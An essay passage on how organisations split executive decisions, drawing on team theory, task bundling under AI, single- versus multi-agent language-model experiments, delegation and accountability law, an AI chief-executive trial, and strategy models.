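An economist would ask how much time it would have taken to tell the controller about the medical department. The controller could have walked round the plant every week, or phoned each department before approving a building. Either habit would take hours and turn up nothing most weeks. The economist would say that an organisation can split any executive decision, and should keep splitting until the next split costs more than it saves. Technology changes those costs, so the stopping point moves.

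### A shared goal and separate information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) shows how to measure what a group loses because no member knows everything. It defines a team as a group whose members all want the same thing but know different things, which separates this loss from any caused by selfishness.

Let *x* be the state of the world. Member *i* sees only a part of it, *y*ᵢ, and follows a rule αᵢ that turns what they see into an action. The team chooses the rules in advance to make its average payoff as large as possible:

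E[ *u*(α₁(*y*₁), …, αₙ(*y*ₙ), *x*) ]

Here *u* is the payoff all team members share. If a phone line or a weekly report would change who sees what, the team can work out its best rules with and without it. The difference in average payoff is the most the team should pay for the line or report.

Suppose the bakery has a shop manager and a wholesale manager who share an oven. Each morning they see how far their own orders are above or below normal (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and decide how much more or less than usual to bake (*a*₁ and *a*₂). A simple payoff of the quadratic kind that Marschak and Radner studied is

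*u* = 2*x*₁*a*₁ + 2*x*₂*a*₂ − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q* *a*₁*a*₂

Each manager gains by following the orders, with diminishing returns. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra baking by one manager raises the other's costs. If the two sets of orders vary independently, managers who never talk do best by following their own orders exactly. An owner who saw both sets would hold one manager back on days when the other was busy. The managers miss out on a share *q*² of what the owner would gain.

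The managers lose 1% of the owner's gain when *q* is 0.1, 25% when it is 0.5, and 81% when it is 0.9. These figures quantify Simon's near-decomposability. When the parts interact weakly, the loss from ignoring the interaction is the square of a small number. If the owner's gain would be $400 a week and *q* is 0.5, the managers lose $100 a week by not talking. Daily phone calls to share their orders are worth making if they cost less than $100 a week.

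But whoever writes the rules must already know *q*. The owner hadn't noticed that the oven and the contract interacted when sending them to different assistants, and team theory doesn't help with an interaction that nobody has noticed.

### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide work, since a village cannot keep a full-time nail maker busy. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), thought that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often what sets the limit. In a simplified form of their model, each member of a team of *n* specialists produces a net amount

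*y* = *A* *n*^θ − λ *n*^β, with β larger than θ

The first term is the gain from specialising, because people with narrower jobs get better at them. The second is the cost of coordinating the team, which eventually grows faster. The best team size is

*n*\* = (θ*A* / βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

With *A* = 100, θ = ½ and β = 1, the best team has 25 people when λ is 10, and each nets 250, compared with 90 for someone working alone. If better communication halves λ to 5, the best team has 100 people. If λ rises to 50, the best team is one person, and the work looks indivisible even though it could still be divided, because coordinating more people would take more than their specialization adds. Becker and Murphy also expected jobs to become narrower as general knowledge grew, because knowledge raises *A*.

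### Sending only the hard cases up

Luis Garicano explained in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) why firms have bosses even when nobody needs supervising. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to someone who has learned the rarer ones. It is often hard to tell who can solve a problem, so workers send it up one level at a time instead of straight to the right person.

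Suppose workers solve a share *p* of their problems alone, and helping with one of the others takes a manager a fraction *t* of the time a worker spends on a problem. One manager can then support

*n* = 1 / (*t*(1 − *p*))

workers. If *t* is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of their problems, that makes 50 workers, and if they solve 90% it makes 100. A telephone lowers *t*, so workers can afford to learn less and ask more. A good training manual raises *p*, so they decide more for themselves. The two inventions therefore move decisions in opposite directions, up the hierarchy and down it.

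The executive at the top of such a hierarchy knows how to solve rare problems and doesn't particularly need to see the whole. This seems to fit some of the requests that Mintzberg's executives dealt with. It fits the bakery badly, because the hierarchy relies on workers recognising when a case is too hard for them. The assistant with the oven had an easy sum with a clear answer, and so had no reason to send it up the hierarchy.

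### Why some jobs stay in one piece

Many forecasts about AI and employment count how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that this is incomplete, because employers pay for jobs rather than tasks and removing a task from a job may be costly. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help the worker with one of them or take it over. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes one over and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, the worker keeps both tasks and does them better with AI's help.

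In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) describes the cost of splitting a job. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a worker who also does simpler tasks earns an expert's wage for them. A lower-paid worker could do the simpler tasks, but would have to reconstruct the work that came before.

Suppose a cake designer who earns $40 an hour spends one hour planning a wedding cake with a couple and two hours ordering supplies and arranging delivery, for a total of $120. A clerk who earns $20 an hour could do the ordering and delivery for $40 less, but would first need two and a half hours, at a cost of $50, to find out what the couple wanted. Splitting the job would bring the total to $130, so the designer does all of it. If an AI system took good notes at the meeting and the clerk could catch up in half an hour, the total would fall to $90, and the clerk would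 take over the ordering and delivery.

The AI in this example does not design cakes or order eggs. The result in Gans's paper most relevant to executive work is that AI which "merely reduces context loss" can rebundle jobs without automating anything. This result is recent and theoretical, and an earlier abstract for the paper dealt with wages and did not include it.

In the model, automation itself can either split jobs or widen them. A machine with standardised interfaces splits the job it enters, much as IBM's connection points let other firms make tape drives, but one that needs an operator who knows the background can widen the operator's job. Gans derives the widening for jobs below the most expert one, so it may not apply to a chief executive.

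Gans's essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) uses the example of a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians, while a technical worker handles quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could have the radiologist both consult and oversee the AI, or it could keep a clinician for consultations and hire a specialist to monitor the model. Gans expects judgment to remain a bottleneck in management, and a manager freed from scheduling could give more attention to a difficult negotiation.

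Some tasks stay bundled because doing one keeps a worker good at another. In the *Workflows and Automation* model, automating the first few tasks in such a bundle adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them for practice. The same may be true of executives. An executive who stopped reading the monthly figures would save an hour but might be slower to notice that a division was in trouble.

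*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers other work, in which the value of the result depends on the product of the qualities of the tasks. A worker who does ten such tasks at 90% of the best possible quality produces a result worth only about 35% of the best possible. Automating one task changes the gain from automating the others, so a firm that considers them one at a time can make the same mistake as the owner with two assistants.

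*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the work of checking AI output. A data scientist who has AI draft a report must check the draft. If AI also fetches the data and runs the analysis, the data scientist still checks only the final report. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply, because giving the step to a person would add another check. The saving requires AI-suitable steps to be next to each other, as they are when a lecturer prepares a class. In tutoring, those steps alternate with questions from the student.

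Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on American occupations. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suitable steps, AI did substantially less of the work where those steps were scattered. The measure of scattering is somewhat uncertain because a language model put each occupation's steps in order. If the pattern holds for executives, days like those Mintzberg recorded would be more like tutoring than lecture preparation.

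In their model, the number of possible ways to arrange the work grows exponentially with the number of steps, but finding the best use of AI in a fixed job of *m* steps takes only about *m*² calculations, because the steps form a line and each one passes its output to the next. There is generally no such shortcut for finding good boundaries in a strategy whose choices affect each other in all directions.

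There is little direct evidence so far on whether AI is making jobs broader or narrower. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related job postings asked for slightly more tasks than other postings, and for combinations that clients had seldom requested before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for the AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same category and month. AI may let one freelancer do a wider range of tasks, or clients may be more likely to mention AI in their larger projects. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

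### What a summary cannot add

Researchers who build systems out of several AI agents face the same choice between one worker and many. An agent here is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and context. Multi-agent systems often do well, but they also tend to do more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked what happens when both sides get the same amount. Their theoretical argument has three steps:

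1. Let *Y* be the right answer and *C* the full context. In a split system, the agent that answers sees only messages *M*, which other agents wrote from *C*.
2. Messages written from *C* cannot contain information about *Y* that *C* lacks. In symbols, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
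3. An agent that has *C* can therefore do at least as well. If nothing better occurred to it, it could write the same messages itself and answer from those.

The accountant who advised the bakery owner could not have known more from the summary than from the owner's whole file.

The argument depends on "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single agent overlooks nothing in a long file. An agent that overlooks things is in effect working from a damaged copy of *C*. Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality then no longer guarantees that this copy is better than a good summary.

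They tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, using models from three families. The budget was the number of "thinking tokens", the small units of text a model produces while reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, a team whose planner divided the question into ordered steps averaged 37.6%, and agents that debated each other averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, too few for much reasoning, the debating agents averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. At every larger budget, the single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best. The margins are small. Short factual questions also put little strain on an agent's context, so this test is close to the case in which the theory predicts that a single agent will do better.

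*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) builds on team theory and reaches a similar conclusion about decisions. It considers networks of agents that share some evidence and pass messages forward. Without new signals from outside, no such network can beat a central decision maker who has the same evidence and reasons from it perfectly. Adding a planner, a critic and a reviewer who all read the same documents doesn't change this.

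A tool that looks something up can help because it brings in new evidence, and a department can help for the same reason. A company's sales staff, for example, hear things from customers that head office doesn't. The theorem compares the company only with a central decision-maker who has that information too, so it doesn't show that head office should ignore the sales staff and decide everything itself.

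Ao and colleagues also showed how to measure what a message loses. Suppose the bakery's expansion has a 90% chance of succeeding if the head baker stays and a 10% chance if the baker leaves, and that staying and leaving are equally likely. Someone who knows whether the baker will stay will forecast 90% or 10%, while someone working from a summary that leaves the baker out will forecast 50%, which is 40 points off either way. If error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, using the summary raises the average error by 0.4², or 0.16. That increase is the loss, and it is zero only when the summary leads to the same forecast as the full file.

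The right content for a summary also depends on what happens next. In another case from Ao and colleagues, a report can hold either the status of several regular resources or the location of a single backup. With ten regular resources and 1,024 possible locations for the backup, both reports are the same length. The status report is enough to answer the most common requests at once, but finding the backup may then take 1,023 checks. With the location report, every request takes at most one check. A firm that judges its summaries by how often they answer a request immediately could choose the wrong kind.

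### Long memories and lossy handoffs

These theorems assume that the central decision maker's performance never degrades. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, instead let it make more mistakes as its context grows. They point out that the ranking in Tran and Kiela's own experiments reversed when the single agent's context was badly corrupted. In their model, a single agent loses performance because of its long context, a chain of fresh agents loses performance at each handoff, and the better system is the one that loses less.

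They measure the cost of a step as −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails. When ε is small, the cost is roughly ε. The whole job succeeds only if every step does, and adding the steps' costs is equivalent to multiplying their chances of success.

Anchan and Sen use the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The negative natural log of a step's success probability is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. At step *t* the single agent has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens in its context, so the negative log is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. It rises from 0.009 at the first step to 0.207 at the hundredth, where the agent fails 19% of the time.

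Now give each transaction to a fresh agent, which starts from a 300-token summary written by the one before. Every agent after the first reads 1,700 tokens and pays 0.0105, plus a handoff loss *h* for whatever the summary left out. Over *L* transactions the totals are:

- single agent: 0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1)
- chain of fresh agents: 0.009 + (*L* − 1)(0.0105 + *h*)

The single agent's total grows with the square of *L*, while the chain's grows linearly, so the chain's total is lower when *L* is greater than 1,000*h* + 1.5. Anchan and Sen's worked example uses *h* = 0.02, which gives a threshold of 21.5, so splitting gives the lower total from 22 transactions upward. The best run length at 0.02 also comes from their example. The other figures in this table follow from their formulas.

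| | Handoff loss 0.02 | Handoff loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one handoff ruins the job | 2% | 18% |
| One-step agents win from | 22 transactions | 202 transactions |
| Chance that either system finishes a ledger of that length | about 52% | practically zero |
| Best number of transactions per agent on a long ledger | 4 or 5 | about 14 |

Even when handoffs are risky, splitting can help on ledgers much shorter than 202 transactions. The chain overtakes a single agent only at that length because it hands off after every transaction, and by then both have almost no chance of finishing. The chain does better if each agent handles more transactions. For long jobs the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/*g*), where *h* is the risk added by each handoff and *g* is the risk that each step adds to every later one by lengthening the context, here 0.002. With *h* at 0.2, two agents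 who take 14 transactions each have a 43% chance of finishing a ledger of 28, compared with 36% for one agent.

The same holds when each handoff does little harm. On a ledger of 100 transactions with *h* at 0.02, one-step agents succeed 5% of the time and five-step agents 16%, while a single agent almost never succeeds. For an organisation, the size of the subtasks can matter as much as whether to split the work.

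If errors did not rise with context, a single agent would do at least as well as several agents splitting the work, on a ledger of any length. Anchan and Sen use this point to reconcile the theorems with MAKER's success on the million-step puzzle, where the handoffs lost almost nothing. The losses had to be that small, because a loss of 0.00001 per handoff would leave a million-step chain with less than one chance in 20,000 of finishing.

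### A test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran the comparison with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It had to keep an exact running balance, and some transactions reversed or released an amount from three to twelve steps earlier, giving only its reference number. One system was a single agent. The other gave every five transactions to a fresh agent with a handoff note. Each system worked through the same 100 ledgers at each length, with these results:

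| Transactions | Single agent: final balance exactly right | Fresh agent every five: final balance exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They had predicted the winner at each length from separate measurements of how errors rise with context and how much is lost in a handoff. Their predicted success rates were within nine percentage points of the actual rates on a second measure, which left out errors in percentage fees.

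This result comes from one model on one task, under conditions that suited splitting. The model ran on its lowest reasoning setting with a cap of 512 tokens per step, and its failure rate rose from about 3% per step with a short context to 71% with a long one. A single agent was predicted to do better below a crossover of 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. No run was shorter than 20 transactions, and the test did not show the predicted single-agent advantage.

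It also showed less about handoffs than about long contexts. The estimated handoff loss was 0.036, but the margin of error ran from below zero to 0.18. The handoffs were also easy. Anchan and Sen told each agent to record the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back more than twelve steps. They knew what the next agent would need because they had designed the ledger. The owner who left the baker's plans out of the summary had no list of what to include.

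How much a long context hurts performance depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot study, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly changed. But with the longest text, it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, usually while giving the right number elsewhere in its reply. Splitting might have greatly improved how well the model followed instructions, but it would not have improved its arithmetic.

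Progress in AI therefore changes which work is worth splitting. Keeping work together gets easier as models read long files more reliably, but splitting it also gets easier as they write better handoff notes.

The economists' position can be tested, despite the objection that they can account for any decision nobody manages to split by saying that splitting it has a very high price. If passing on context becomes much easier and nothing else changes, some work that used to stay together should be split, as the cake designer's was. But if Barnard was right that some executive knowledge cannot be put into words, better notes should make little difference to the decisions that rest on it.

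Measuring the loss from a particular split is harder. Anchan and Sen measured their handoff loss by running the same five transactions twice on each of 100 ledgers, once from the full history and once from a note. A supermarket chain could do something similar with its records of store openings. But a company deciding whether to buy its largest rival gets only one attempt, so it has to estimate what a summary would lose. Those who have already read the whole file can estimate that best.

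## The case that what cannot be split off is responsibility

A company that wants to buy its largest rival can hire bankers to value the rival, lawyers to read its contracts and consultants to plan the merger. These advisers may well know more about the deal than anyone on the company's board. The directors still have to vote on it, and if the purchase goes badly, shareholders can sue them or vote them out.

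People who hold the fourth position think anyone can do the thinking, in pieces or as a whole, provided that somebody has the right to decide and must answer for the result. On this view, executives don't need the feeling for the whole that Barnard described, and organisations keep some decisions even when an outsider would decide better.

### Who signs and who decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options has good reason not to, because an uninformed choice could easily be worse.

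In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The boss finds out what each is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who has found out picks the best project for the boss, worth *B*. If only the subordinate knows, the boss approves the subordinate's favourite. On average this is worth α*B* to the boss, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Leaving out the cost of the boss's time, the boss's average gain is

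*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose the manager of the bakery's second shop proposes new products and the owner has to approve them. The best product for the owner would bring in $400 a week. There is a 60% chance that the manager also likes it best, so α is 0.6. Otherwise, the manager prefers something easy to bake that earns the owner nothing. In the model, subordinates investigate less when the boss is more likely to overrule them. A simple way to represent this is *e* = 1 − *E*.

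| How often the owner knows the options | How often the manager knows them | How often the manager's choice goes through because the owner knows no better | Owner's average weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always | 100% | $240 |
| 10% of the time | 90% | 81% | $234 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 25% | $260 |

The owner signs every approval in all three rows. In the top row the owner is a rubber stamp and does fairly well. Checking one time in ten makes things slightly worse, because it discourages the manager more than it improves the choices. Even if the owner's time is free, checking pays with these numbers only when the owner knows the options more than a third of the time. An owner who refused to sign anything unexamined would do worse still, earning $40 a week if they knew the options 10% of the time.

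The right to approve projects can still be useful to an owner who knows nothing about them. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would lose money, the owner can refuse to approve any until the subordinate produces evidence that rules those out. This works only if the owner can verify the evidence.

Overwork and urgency both push bosses towards rubber-stamping. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it.

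In the model, a single subordinate has the information. When the owner splits a question among several helpers, there may be nobody with real authority. The owner who accepted both assistants' advice against the oven and the contract was responsible for giving up $400 a week, but nobody had considered the oven and the contract together and decided against them.

### What the US government may not contract out

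Governments have had to list the decisions that must stay in-house, and these lists are a useful test of the fourth position. US federal agencies may not hire contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform them. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) explained how to apply the definition in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). OFPP corrected the letter the following year to address it to all executive departments, not just the civilian ones.

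The letter contains two tests, and a function that meets either one must stay with federal employees:

- Nature: the work uses the sovereign powers of the United States, as when an officer arrests someone or a judge sends a convicted person to prison.
- Discretion: the work commits the government to one course of action when others were open, and existing guidance doesn't already set a range of acceptable decisions and provide for oversight.

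Under the discretion test, an agency can divide a decision into quite small parts. A contractor may sell surplus government property at prices within a range the agency has set, but officials must decide what to sell and on what terms. A contractor may also study the options for a new policy, but officials must settle its final form.

OFPP justified this on grounds of accountability. It wanted decisions of significant public interest to be made by people who are "ultimately accountable to the President" and subject to the laws on federal employees' conduct. It added that contractors may have motives other than the public interest and may be outside the government's management controls. None of these reasons concerns how well a contractor could make the decision.

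The rules are changing, though mostly in form. *FAR Overhaul*, the overhauled acquisition regulation, keeps the ban and lists 20 functions, including setting budget strategy, directing federal employees and awarding contracts. OFPP's letter had 24 examples. The new list omits some of them, such as combat and the choice of grant recipients, but it is not meant to be exhaustive. Before an agency seeks bids, an official must also state in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

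In June 2026 the council that writes the regulation proposed to make the overhaul permanent. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the section on inherently governmental functions would move but its standard would stay the same. Sections not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed them. The proposals gave no date for final rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

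### Knowing enough to disagree

OFPP's letter also has a separate category of "critical functions", which an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. One example is analysing, for the tax service's taxpayer advocate, which parts of tax law burden taxpayers most. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must keep enough skilled employees to understand what it needs, come up with alternatives, and carry on if the contractor fails. OFPP declined to list critical functions because they depend on each agency's mission.

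Inherently governmental functions also carry a knowledge requirement. A contractor may draft the memo that supports a negotiated price, but a government employee has to review and approve it. OFPP said this approval must not be a "rubber stamp", which it described as depending completely on the contractor's superior knowledge, without being able to evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss is in nearly the same position. OFPP also told agencies to consider whether time pressure would restrict their officials' power of final approval. If so, the government may have to do the work itself.

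Company law similarly lets directors delegate much of the analysis, though they still owe duties to the company and its stockholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the statute puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board can leave daily management to officers and give many of its own powers to committees, but a committee cannot approve a merger that the law requires stockholders to vote on. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

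Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore lost more than £800 million, and the government sought to disqualify several of its former directors. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the English High Court held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but must continue to supervise them and to understand the business well enough to do so.

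Financial regulators apply the same idea to outside suppliers. Under a 2017 European Union regulation, investment firms may outsource important functions only if senior management does not delegate its responsibility. The firm must keep the same obligations to its clients and retain the expertise to supervise the supplier. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Banking Authority warned banks against becoming "empty shells", with a licence but too little substance of their own.

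### What the lists track

A rough sorting of examples from the US regulation shows that the reserved work is not the work that needs the most context. This suggests that the purpose of these rules is not to protect judgments that need the whole picture.

| | Federal employees must do it | Contractors may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a wide view | Determining foreign policy; setting budget priorities | Developing strategy options; helping to plan a reorganisation |
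| Needs a narrower view | Interviewing a job applicant; approving a licence | Examining routine invoices |

Planning a reorganisation probably requires more knowledge of an agency than interviewing one job applicant. Yet only an official may hold the interview, while a contractor may help with the plan, though the regulation warns that such help can become work reserved for officials. The lists follow the power to bind the government or affect someone's rights much more closely than the amount of context a task needs, which supports the fourth position.

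The way companies allocate decisions is harder to interpret. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms have traditionally kept long-term investment, advertising and union bargaining at the centre, and left manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. They explain this by conflicting interests, since a division head may ignore harm to the rest of the firm. But the centralised decisions are those that affect other divisions, so someone who believes in integrative judgment would expect the same pattern. Aghion and Tirole rely on casual observation here and say that only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

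The rules on knowledge are the main problem for the pure form of the fourth position. If organisations only needed someone to blame, they could pay a person with good insurance to sign whatever the advisers sent. OFPP's ban on rubber stamps and the Barings judgment rule this out. Aghion and Tirole also describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should partly follow real authority. On that view, a director or parent company with fewer activities to watch should bear more of the liability, presumably because they could have known more.

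A defender can reply that the knowledge serves the responsibility, since people cannot properly answer for a choice they had no means of questioning. That seems right, but it means that whoever is responsible must keep some understanding. They need less than Barnard would have wanted, since an official can judge whether a price is fair without being able to write the whole cost study. But firms that outsourced their engineering found that this understanding can be hard to keep, and a safety plan that relies on human approval needs approvers who have it.

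Rules about approval also mostly require knowledge of a single proposal and its alternatives, so they do little to ensure that someone considers interacting proposals together.

### Plans for AI chief executives

In December 2025, Higgins's *AI's Next Challenge* quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, as saying that a chief executive's job may be "one of the easier things" for AI to do. The following July, a startup called Skyfall AI announced a test. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only the legal and regulatory duties of signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank accounts and filing taxes. The aim was to double the business's revenue in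 six months.

This division of labour, which leaves responsibility with people, is almost exactly what the fourth position recommends, but Skyfall would keep the thinking together in one AI system. Its chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, argued that automating the job takes a comprehensive system that understands, for example, how marketing spending affects sales and how staffing changes affect productivity.

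Skyfall was still looking for a business to buy when BetaKit interviewed Pasupalak that month for *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). It wanted one that the owner ran alone or with at most five workers, who would receive a departure package. Pasupalak conceded that the AI could not replicate some human skills, such as managing business relationships. Skyfall would reduce human involvement gradually, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, so people might make many of the early decisions.

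An AI system is not a legal person, so a customer or tax office with a complaint would have to pursue the business or the people behind it. Delaware law requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, even if an AI system has the title of chief executive. PYMNTS notes that NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, gave the title of rotating chief executive to a virtual executive named Tang Yu.

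Even if Skyfall doubled the revenue, that would not show that people contributed only their signatures. A log of every time someone stepped in over a price, a refund or an angry supplier would be better evidence. Skyfall has said it will document the experiment publicly, including any failures.

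## How strongly strategic choices depend on one another

Skyfall wants to keep the thinking in one AI system because business decisions affect each other. Nobody in this debate denies that, but the four positions differ on how strong the effects are. If strategic choices barely interact, an organisation is close to what Simon called nearly decomposable, and it can give each choice to a different person with little loss. But when they interact strongly, choices that are each sensible on their own can add up to a bad plan, as they did in the bakery.

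### A company stuck on its second-best plan

Suppose a furniture company's product department chooses between standard and premium furniture, and its production department chooses between one large line and small batches. The company's yearly profit depends on both choices.

| | Large line | Small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard furniture | 10 | 3 |
| Premium furniture | 4 | 14 |

The company makes standard furniture on a large line and earns $10 million. Profit falls to $4 million if only the product department changes, and to $3 million if only the production department does. If both changed, the company would earn $14 million, but it misses this plan because each department is right to refuse to change alone.

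Suppose both departments know the table and want the company to do well, but neither can see what the other will decide. Let *p* be the probability that the product department assigns to production moving to small batches. Premium furniture then earns 4 + 10*p* on average and standard furniture earns 10 − 7*p*, so the product department should switch if *p* is above 6/17, or about 35%. By the same reasoning, production should switch if it thinks the chance of premium furniture is above 7/17, or about 41%. Neither needs to be certain that the other will switch, but if each expects the other to carry on as before, neither will.

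A single announcement, "we are going premium", can get both departments to change what they do if they believe it. Production can then choose its machines and batch sizes without knowing anything about the customers.

### A few choices that guide the rest

*A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013) defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". In the published version, the core choices can force the others as well as guide them. By this definition, a company lacks a strategy when its actions each make sense alone but not together.

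Van den Steen then showed that a strategy in this sense is also the equilibrium outcome of a "strategy formulation game", in which many people each make one choice in a shared project:

1. A strategist starts out knowing how much each choice matters and how much each pair of choices needs to fit, but not which options are right or which ones fit together.
2. The strategist pays to investigate some of the choices and then announces a few decisions.
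3. Everyone else learns the facts about their own choice and its links, and decides without seeing what the others do.

The project earns

Π = Σ αₖ*I*ₖ + Σ γₖₗ*I*ₖₗ

Here *I*ₖ is 1 if choice *k* is right taken alone and 0 if not, and *I*ₖₗ is 1 if choices *k* and *l* fit together. The weight α measures how much it is worth to get a choice right, and γ how much it is worth for two choices to fit. Without a strategist, people tend to get their own choices right, but the choices fit together only by luck.

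In one of Van den Steen's examples there are 1,000 choices, every α is 1 and every γ is 5. Each choice has endless options, so choices made separately almost never fit together. If 1,000 people each make one choice separately, they earn 1,000 in total. If the strategist investigates and announces one choice and the other 999 people fit theirs to it, earning 5 each, the total is 1 + 999 × 5, or 4,996, the best possible. This works when everybody cares about the whole project. When people care only about their own part, the strategist usually has to settle six or seven choices.

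The theory also gives some less obvious answers about which choices belong in the core:

- **Interactions.** A choice that affects no other choice is never strategic, however much money depends on it. An airline's fuel hedging can make or break its year, but it seldom tells anyone which customers to target. A decision to be the low-cost airline guides hundreds of others.
- **Irreversibility.** In the mid-1980s the brewer Coors had to decide whether to build a large brewery on the East Coast, which made sense only if it meant to sell nationally. The brewery was the irreversible choice, but the choice between a regional and a national market should have guided it. Irreversible choices make a strategy more valuable without necessarily being part of it.
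- **Uncertainty.** "Maximise shareholder value" guides nobody, because everyone expected it already. A decision not to serve an attractive group of customers is more useful because people would otherwise have guessed wrong. However, if the strategist may still change course after announcing a decision, others have less reason to rely on it.

People who think almost all executive work can be split can cite this theory, since more than 99% of the choices in the large example go to people with only local knowledge. So can people who want one person to understand the whole, since somebody has to pick the core. The theory fits Brooks, who wanted a few people to write the rules and hundreds to work within them, better than it fits Barnard.

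It also suggests that the strategist has to know how strongly the choices are linked, but needs details about only a few of them and could send someone else to collect those details.

But in the model, the strategist knows the strength of every link from the start, which the bakery owner did not. In the example with 1,000 choices, every pair is linked equally, so any choice can serve as the core and nobody has to find the central ones. Van den Steen also points out that with endless options, no choice in the model ever fits several others at once. The model therefore leaves out choices like a real production plan, which has to suit the product, the budget and the available staff together. Such choices are much closer to what Barnard had in mind.

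### Counting the places to get stuck

The furniture company could get stuck in only one place. Management scholars study larger cases with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study genes. In the model, a company makes *N* yes-or-no choices, and each choice's contribution to performance depends on that choice and *K* others. For every combination of those *K* + 1 choices, a computer draws a contribution at random between 0 and 1. The company's performance is the average of its *N* contributions.

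A local peak is a combination of choices that no single change can improve. The furniture company has two, at $10 million and $14 million. When *K* is 0, there is only one peak, and a company can reach it by making each choice separately.

At the other extreme, *K* is *N* − 1 and every choice affects every other. Changing any one choice then redraws the company's whole performance. A combination is a peak if it beats the *N* combinations that differ from it by one choice, so it must be the best of *N* + 1 random draws, which happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* combinations, so the average number of peaks is

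2^*N* / (*N* + 1)

Suppose a company faces ten yes-or-no choices, and the payoff of each depends on all the others. If payoffs are assigned at random, there are on average 1,024/11, or about 93, local peaks, meaning combinations that no single change can improve. A company that improves one thing at a time will stop at the first peak it reaches, and only one of them is the best.

The arrangement of the links between choices matters so much that their number matters less than one might expect. In *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007) simulated companies that each had 12 choices with 24 links among those choices, and rearranged the links.

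| Arrangement of the 24 links | Average number of peaks | Companies that reached the best peak by single changes |
|---|---|---|
| A few choices influence all the others | 3.4 | 56% |
| Links placed at random | 10.7 | 29% |
| A few choices depend on all the others | 129 | 3% |

In the first arrangement, once a company has settled three core choices, it can find the answer to each of the other nine without looking at the rest. Three yes-or-no choices have only eight combinations, so there can be at most eight peaks. Settling the small core first and then splitting up the remaining choices works very well here.

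Ghemawat and Levinthal (2008), in *Choice Interactions and Business Strategy*, used a version of the NK model to study how fully a company must spell out its strategy. They fixed some choices at their best values and left the rest to imperfect search. According to Van den Steen, this worked quite well even when the landscape had many peaks, especially when the fixed choices were central rather than random.

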